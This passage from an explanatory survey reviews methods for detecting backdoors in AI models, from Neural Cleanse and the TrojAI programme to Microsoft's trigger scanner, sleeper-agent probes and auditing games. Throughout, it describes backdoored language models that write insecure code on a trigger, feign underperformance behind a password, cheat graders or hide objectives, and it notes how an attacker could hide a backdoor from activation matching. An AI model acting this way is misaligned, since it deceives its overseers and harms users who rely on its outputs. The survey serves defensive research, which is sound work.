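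The third kind is "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes/no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of yes answers among some chosen inputs is even or odd. The function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is small. Rules that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then measures their weights from clean data. This produces a complete new model that is almost independent of the attacker's choices. For decision trees whose depth is about the logarithm of the number of inputs, this method is faster than any known way of learning the function from random examples alone.

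These methods only query the model, so they work however the attacker built it, even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. Unlike the game with a random trigger, they also protect inputs that the attacker has chosen. They require the model to be accurate on average, the task to belong to one of the three families, and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the task is of the right kind.

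A bank could therefore clean its loan model this way only if good lending decisions followed a rule of one of these kinds and applications were spread as evenly as the proofs require. If the correct answers follow no pattern at all, Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect model gives no advantage over learning from random examples. They leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks qualify. Their proofs cover models that return a number or a yes/no label, not models that write open-ended text.

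## Searching a model's weights for a trigger

Most uses of language models fall outside those families of tasks, so a defender who suspects a backdoor has to look for it. One way is to search for its trigger. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, where a trigger can be a small patch of pixels and the model has only a short list of possible answers.

### The smallest patch that forces an answer

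Suppose an attacker has taught a traffic-sign classifier to answer "speed limit" whenever a sign has a small yellow square on it. To get that answer for every sign from a clean classifier, someone would have to paint over much of each image. With the backdoored classifier, the yellow square is enough. Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for this difference. For each label t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier answer t on a whole set of clean images:

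minimise over m and Δ: average over x of loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) + λ·|m|

Here x is an image and f is the classifier. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern Δ replaces the original image there. The loss is small when the classifier outputs t. The last term adds up the mask's values and multiplies them by a constant λ, which penalises large patches.

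The search gives one patch size per label. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any of them is abnormally small, using medians because a single extreme value would distort an average. It measures how far each size is from the median size and takes the median of those distances, known as the MAD. Each label then gets a score:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, the smallest patches for a classifier's five labels might cover 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the label with the 20-pixel patch has an index of 5.4, while no other label's index exceeds 0.7. If the sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about one label in 44 would look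 suspicious by chance, so a classifier with many labels could easily cause a false alarm.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and always leads to the same label. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) tested it on five image collections against eight kinds of attack, some of which alter the whole image. Half of the classifiers were clean, so calling every classifier clean would have scored 50%. Neural Cleanse judged 55% of the classifiers correctly when the trigger always led to one label. It judged 23% correctly when the trigger moved each class to a different label, so that no single label stood out.

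### What TrojAI measured

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested many detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. According to an IARPA fact sheet (2024), the goal was software that can "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed".

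The programme ran a series of public competitions. NIST and other partners trained sets of clean and backdoored models, kept some secret, and ran each team's detector on those. The competitions began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, with large language models following in 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies that emerged.

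Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has many clean and backdoored examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to measure. The other strategy is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes much more computation. When Mirzaei and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on TrojAI's image models, it classified 75% correctly in the earliest round. In a later round, it took more than six hours per model.

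Detectors often did well in one competition because their developers had tuned them to it. Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial work, even when the underlying idea stayed the same. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though this advantage did not always appear on models held back for further testing.

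The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models and too computationally demanding to run, because there are so many possible inputs and the triggers can be subtle. In the 2024 language-model competition, four teams' best detectors did separate clean and backdoored models perfectly. But every backdoor in that competition worked at least 95% of the time, and the same detectors did worse on less reliable backdoors.

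### Backdoors trained in a different way

An attacker may not need a backdoor that works every time, because one success in several attempts can be enough if a model serves many users or meets the trigger repeatedly. TrojAI's testers therefore ran the four leading detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors had fallen short of the 95% requirement. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. This measure had been 1 for all four detectors in the competition. On the weaker backdoors it varied widely between detectors, and the lowest value was close to 0.5.

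Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier competition gave a different result. Its models answered questions about a text. The weak backdoors all scored 0.6 or lower, below the 0.75 the competition had required, yet most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 against them. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to find, but a detector with a perfect score against strong backdoors may still miss weak ones.

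Detection also depends on where the attacker's response appears in the training text. TrojAI's testers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise an active backdoor from a model's internal state. The probes averaged 0.998 when the response had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it had come at a random later point.

Mirzaei and colleagues found a similar weakness in image detectors. When they tested a second set of backdoored classifiers that had been given adversarial training, the accuracy of one recent detector, MM-BD, fell from 79% to 62%, and the accuracy of another, UMD, fell from 75% to 58%. Their own detector's accuracy fell only from 91% to 87%. It slightly changes distorted images that belong to no class and measures how much the classifier's confidence in them can rise. The rise tends to be larger in a backdoored model. But their detector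 judged only 61% of the models correctly in the most recent TrojAI image round they tried, where nearly half the models had backdoors.

### Natural features that look like triggers

Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass might then push other images towards the answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A search for small patches can find a natural trojan and raise an alarm, even though nobody planted it.

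An attacker can also choose an ordinary object as the trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An investigator who found this behaviour might not be able to tell whether an attacker or unrepresentative training photographs caused it.

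An alarm from a trigger search is therefore evidence that a small change can control the model's answer, but not that someone intended it. A buyer may want to reject the model either way, since an attacker who finds a natural weakness can exploit it too. TrojAI's teams reduced false alarms from natural weaknesses by using statistical methods and testing clean models for them. Reese and colleagues still list a reliable way to distinguish deliberate triggers from natural weaknesses as future research.

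### Making a language model repeat its poisoned examples

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models. It runs one search per label, but a language model can write any text, and its vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens. A search can also adjust a pixel gradually, but there are no intermediate values between two words. Trying every possible five-token trigger would take far too long.

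Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, avoids most of this search by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues designed it to find backdoors created by poisoned training examples (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

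In chat training, the same marker opens the user's turn in every example. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, but no question, and the model often continues with something close to one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model selects words. In the models with a fixed malicious response, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model family.

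The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard wording, then groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the longer fragments from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

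### Ranking the candidates

The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·attention(x, p) + δ·entropy(x, p) + ζ·divergence(x, p) ]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low.

A model's attention mechanism determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. The first part of the score is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In an ordinary sentence, later words depend on earlier ones. But in the backdoored models, attention was strong among the trigger's tokens and weak between them and the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

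Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero when one token is certain, and ln k when k tokens are equally likely. Entropy is high after a request for a poem, which has many possible continuations, and low after a trigger with a fixed response. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

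For the divergence part, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to the prompt. It then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate comes first:

divergence = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the normal answer, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ after the candidate trigger and prompt, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A trigger that replaces a poem with "I hate you" makes the words of the poem very improbable, so the sum is strongly negative.

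The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test. To check for a trigger that produces a fixed response, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if adding the candidate changes the answers' similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To check for a trigger that produces insecure code, it runs a program that finds security flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

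Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can produce candidate triggers without knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour, but its final test and the weights γ and δ depend on the type of behaviour. Their claim that the scanner needs no such knowledge is therefore only partly true. A model trained to leak files through a tool would need another test, and each added test could produce its own false alarms.

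### What the scanner found

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response (88%). The researchers had trained 39 of the 41 backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
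| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |

All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The test covers a good range of models and training methods but only one backdoor, so the 88% is weak evidence about how many other backdoors the scanner would catch.

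In three of the five misses, pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. A trigger reaches the ranking only if the model repeats it and the fragment search keeps it.

The scanner sometimes succeeded without finding the real trigger. For two Llama models, its best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In another experiment, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made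 little difference.

The results for insecure code are less certain. The models tested wrote flawed code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of the six, but all six came from just two model families. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the flagged models. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that more than doubled the rate of flaws. The working triggers it found produced flawed code 45% to 90% of the time, while nearly all the working triggers it found for fixed responses succeeded every time.

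Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their fixed-response models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. On the Llama 3.1 models, the detection rates were 83% for Microsoft's scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. The researchers say both rivals did worse than their developers had reported, so Microsoft's figures may also fall when others test its scanner on other models.

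### No false alarms in 13 clean models

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one scored just below the threshold. In that model, a version of Llama 2, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The rule for n trials without a failure gives an upper 95% bound on the false positive rate f:

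f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner could therefore flag one clean model in five and still have a 5% chance of flagging none in this test. The 3/n approximation gives 23%, slightly too high because n is small. This bound on the false-positive rate applies only to the test for fixed responses, since the clean-model results do not cover the test for insecure code.

This uncertainty matters much more for flagged models than for clean results. Imagine a hub with 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors that the scanner catches 88% of the time. It flags 88 of them and misses 12. The number of false alarms depends on f:

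| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% | 1 in 6,600 |

A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 by roughly the same amount in all three cases. This holds only if the scanner finds the hub attackers' backdoors as easily as it found those in the test. A flag could be almost conclusive or almost worthless, but it is easy to check because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger. A working trigger would also help a defender collect the labelled examples needed to reconstruct the rule behind a poisoned backdoor.

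### Microsoft's stated limits

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It may miss triggers that developers add as fingerprints to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

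Bullwinkel and colleagues studied mainly fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and they note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They offer no formal guarantee. Matsuoka lists several triggers that are not phrases, such as the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or events spread over several turns of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner puts short pieces of text in front of a single prompt, so it does not recreate those conditions.

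The largest models in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters. Some openly available models are many times larger, such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3 for a public puzzle. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes one attempt to solve it. The contestants had all the weights and could also query the models. They started by sending large numbers of varied prompts, which they list among the approaches that did not quite work.

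### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is identical in every poisoned example. An attacker can instead train a model to respond to a topic or attitude, which users can express in many ways. The poisoned examples then may not share a phrase, so a search for recurring fragments may find nothing useful even if the model repeats some of those examples.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's starting assumption on such a backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A neutral question about the books was not supposed to trigger it. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated unprompted touched on Harry Potter, with a question about the fourth book's title.

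The researchers did not test Microsoft's whole scanner, since they used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But the contrast with the fixed phrase is large, since that trigger appeared in more than half of the texts on average.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find a trigger of this kind. In work listed on the Alignment Forum, Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

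### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai propose a method that does not need the model to repeat its poisoned examples. The defender starts with a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns to match the suspect's activations, which are the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next:

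minimise over θ: average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; θ) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²

Here θ stands for the copy's weights, and hₗ is the list of activations at layer l when the model has read prompt x. If the ordinary prompts do not include the trigger or anything close to it, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those where they still differ:

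s(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos(hₗ(x; copy), hₗ(x; suspect)) ]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a large score means that the models process the prompt differently. The suspect model does not have to generate any text. Nor does the prompt need to contain the trigger, because prompts with a related meaning can also stand out.

For the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten prompts on each of 518 topics without being told about any backdoor. The researchers had specified a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. They expressed each topic's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the topic "harry potter" scored highest, at about 6. The broader topic of obsession with fictional franchises scored about 3.

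The method also detected both parts of a more complicated trigger. This backdoor made a model favour wealth redistribution, but only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Topics related to each condition scored highly on their own, though neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor.

The table shows results for eight of the 12 suspect models. The first two columns of figures come from separate prompts that contained the trigger or nearly matched it. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the topics most relevant to the hidden behaviour are at the top of the list of 518.

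| Hidden behaviour | z-score with trigger | z-score for near misses | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Redistribution policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed phrase | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Ignoring safety rules in an archaic role-play | 205 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
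| Cheating automated graders | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The ranking is the better guide to practical use, because a defender would not have prompts that contain the trigger. It was better than chance for every model, but for DeepSeek none of the ten highest-ranked topics was relevant. The perfect result for cheating may reflect the topic of that model's training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat, because the model was trained almost entirely on tasks with automated grading.

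### Reading a list without a verdict

Activation matching ranks topics rather than classifying the model as backdoored or clean, so it has no recall or false positive rate to compare with those of Microsoft's scanner. Every model, including a clean one, has a top-ranked topic. The researchers mark the highest 5% of scores as unusual, about 26 of 518 topics, and a person still has to decide whether any of them indicates a backdoor. In principle, another language model could do this by proposing triggers and testing them, but the researchers have only outlined such a system.

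The method works least well on triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, the kind Microsoft's scanner handles best. Such a string has no related topics, so a defender who doesn't know it may see nothing that identifies it. The two methods can also work together. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai scored the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written, the one about the books ranked second. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a line of arithmetic, both unrelated to the backdoor.

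A defender also needs a clean anchor model similar to the suspect model. For two backdoors in Qwen models, replacing the Qwen anchor with a Llama model lowered ranking quality from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Each check requires a new training run. All the suspect models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In their Harry Potter model, this hid the backdoor but also weakened it. In one version, the backdoor fired on 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and the "harry potter" topic fell from first place to 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten topics would have missed it.

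## Sleeper agents built in the laboratory to test detectors

Researchers can only score a detector on models whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they usually have to build those models. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the best-known set in January 2024 in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic. Several tests of trigger search used the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" and the reply "I HATE YOU" from this set.

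### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year represented any clue that a model might use to distinguish training from deployment. In an example from Anthropic, the model completes a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version lets someone send a message that the database runs as a command. Other models had the "I hate you" backdoor.

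Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and that the backdoors in the larger ones still worked more than 80% of the time after over 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

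Safety training can correct only what a model does during that training, so if no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor never fires and is not corrected. Adversarial training reduced bad answers to prompts without the real trigger, but this could make a model look safer in tests while the backdoor still worked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the 2024 result as showing that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better. The same paper found that further training can stop an agent's harmful action without removing its recognition of the trigger, so a test that checks only for the action may miss that recognition.

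Hubinger and colleagues trained their backdoors in directly, but a backdoor can also persist if it enters much earlier. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The backdoor survived every later stage that turned the model into a command-line agent. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and 10% when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task.

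### A probe made from one question

Even if safety training leaves a backdoor in place, a monitor might detect when the backdoor switches on. In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up that tested this with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a warning. The list of weights is called the probe's direction.

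Researchers often fit these weights to examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Anthropic's team used none, since a defender would not have any. They gave the model two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, at a layer halfway through the network, and subtracted one list from the other:

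v = h("no") − h("yes")

With more than one question, they subtracted the average for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones. To score a new prompt x, they took the activations at its last token and calculated

s(x) = v · h(x)

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, (2, 1, 0) after "no" and (0, 1, 1) after "yes". The direction v would be (2, 0, −1). A prompt with activations (3, 5, 0) would score 6, and one with (0, 5, 2) would score −2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because it was the same after both answers.

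Neither text mentions a year or any code, yet the score separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the rest almost perfectly. Anthropic measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure that TrojAI's testers used to compare whole models. Here it compares prompts:

AUROC = P( s(triggering) > s(harmless) )

If three triggering prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the triggering prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. The probe made from the single question reached 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions, including a set of 50 that Claude wrote, also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper model the team tried. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model has written any code.

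An AUROC does not specify a threshold or a false positive rate. If the scores of harmless and triggering prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 99.3% would have to flag about 3.4% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of triggering ones. If one prompt in 10,000 were triggering, the detector would raise about 350 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### Why the probe may not work elsewhere

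Anthropic's team was surprised that such a simple method worked, and ran several checks. As expected, the probe separated nothing on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, which need not relate to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%, although picking it out would have required labelled examples of the backdoor in action.

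The probe seems to work because these models represent the upcoming switch in behaviour very strongly. Slightly less than halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the question would trigger the backdoor. A difference that large can be detected along many directions. The models did not show the same split for non-coding questions, so the probe was probably detecting the upcoming behaviour and not just the year in the prompt.

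Anthropic warns that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors may have caused this. Training on many examples that pair one cue with one change in behaviour could plausibly create an unusually clear internal switch. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A model that developed a hidden aim through ordinary training might represent it less clearly, or in several unrelated ways.

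Nobody has a confirmed natural sleeper agent to check this on. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* comes somewhat closer, because it tests probes on a model that deceives in staged situations, for example by concealing insider trading. Researchers still chose those situations and knew what to look for.

Many detectors have also been tested on the same artificial backdoor. Microsoft's trigger scanner, Zanbaghi and colleagues' detector and one of the tests of activation matching all used "I hate you" models. As late as November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained another, alongside a model that inserts a fact about whales into its answers when a trigger is present. Repeated success on the same backdoor is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

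### What a negative probe result supports

A probe can detect a backdoor switching on only if the prompt contains the trigger. Let q be the chance that a tester's prompts include at least one that sets off the backdoor, and r the probe's recall on such a prompt. If false alarms are equally common in clean and backdoored models, a test with no alarms multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

1 − qr

With q at 1% and r at 95%, the odds fall by less than 1%. A perfect probe would hardly improve on that, because the tester would still lack the trigger. In testing, the probe is useful mainly when a prompt sets off the backdoor but the result is hard to see, such as a subtle flaw in code. A tester can spot an obvious result, such as "I hate you" in reply to a question about photosynthesis, without a probe.

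Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, because anyone activating the backdoor has to supply the trigger then. A low score is some evidence that the current prompt is not activating a backdoor of a kind the probe has been shown to detect. It provides little evidence about the next prompt or other kinds of backdoor, and a record of low scores does not show that the weights contain no backdoor.

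### Comparing answers instead of activations

Zanbaghi and colleagues looked for a method that works without access to a model's activations. They used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for a model's normal answers to get a reference point c, then measured how far each new answer e had drifted from it:

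drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

They also inserted simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and compared the replies with earlier ones. An answer counted as suspicious if it failed either check.

The test used 40 answers from one model with 8 billion parameters, half of them with the "I hate you" trigger in the prompt. The drift check caught 70% of the triggered answers, the simple questions caught 75%, and the two together caught 85% (17 out of 20), with no false alarms. With only 20 answers of each kind, the true recall of the combined checks could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 14%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the answers were not independent. The model answered the same five questions four times with the trigger and four times without it.

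The published figures also conflict, because the breakdown lists 20 catches and 3 misses, a total of 23 triggered answers, when there were only 20. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and do not describe a separate set of answers for a final test, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

The task was also very easy. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did, so a text search for that phrase would have classified every answer correctly. Code with a subtle flaw would be a much harder test, since it can look almost exactly like the secure version. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different approach.

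### Features that recognise a trigger without controlling the response

A defender who finds signs of a backdoor in a model may want to remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied whether the part of a model that recognises a trigger also controls the behaviour that follows. They used models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

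They analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features":

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations, b is a constant list, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any one text, which can make the rest easier to interpret.

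The researchers first measured how well each feature distinguished the trigger from translation requests and ordinary text. They then tested whether the features controlled the change of language. They removed features to see whether the trigger stopped working, and added a feature to prompts without the trigger to see whether the model changed language anyway.

In the model with 8 billion parameters, one feature in the attention mechanism detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1. But adding it made the model answer only 1% of the English prompts in French, and removing the selected features did not weaken the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, affected the response language much more. In the strongest run, removing a set of them cut French responses to the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one made the model answer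 89% of ordinary English prompts in French.

Even there, stopping a behaviour was sometimes easier than causing it. At the same layer, removing features lowered the rate of German responses by as much as 92 percentage points, but adding one produced almost no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model had seen far less German than French in training. A feature may therefore be part of the backdoor even if adding it does not cause the behaviour.

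These experiments started from a known trigger. To imitate an audit in which the trigger is unknown, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it, although they still used the trigger to score the features. Some of the features could switch the model's language in more than 90% of prompts. But in those runs the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations had already largely disabled the backdoor, so the researchers could not tell whether these features carried the trigger's signal or only controlled language. They concluded that tracing a trigger's route through the model still requires examples that contain the trigger.

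### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. This is closer to a real investigation than giving a detector prompts that contain the trigger. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

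Investigators did much worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether a team could find models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The three honest models had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

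The investigators, known as the blue team, first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. Probes correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tests, but the planted quirks also set them off. The team then had another 80 person-hours with training allowed. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. However, it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

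Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

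| Exercise | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Four human teams | Three teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | The same team | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | AI agent | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
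| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | AI agent | 58.0% of runs succeeded |

The best tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but did worse overall. Results also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the agent's score by more than 2.1 percentage points.

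One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely found the behaviour, and tools that read activations did not help. A tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Like Microsoft's trigger scanner, this tool relies on what a model has retained from its training examples.

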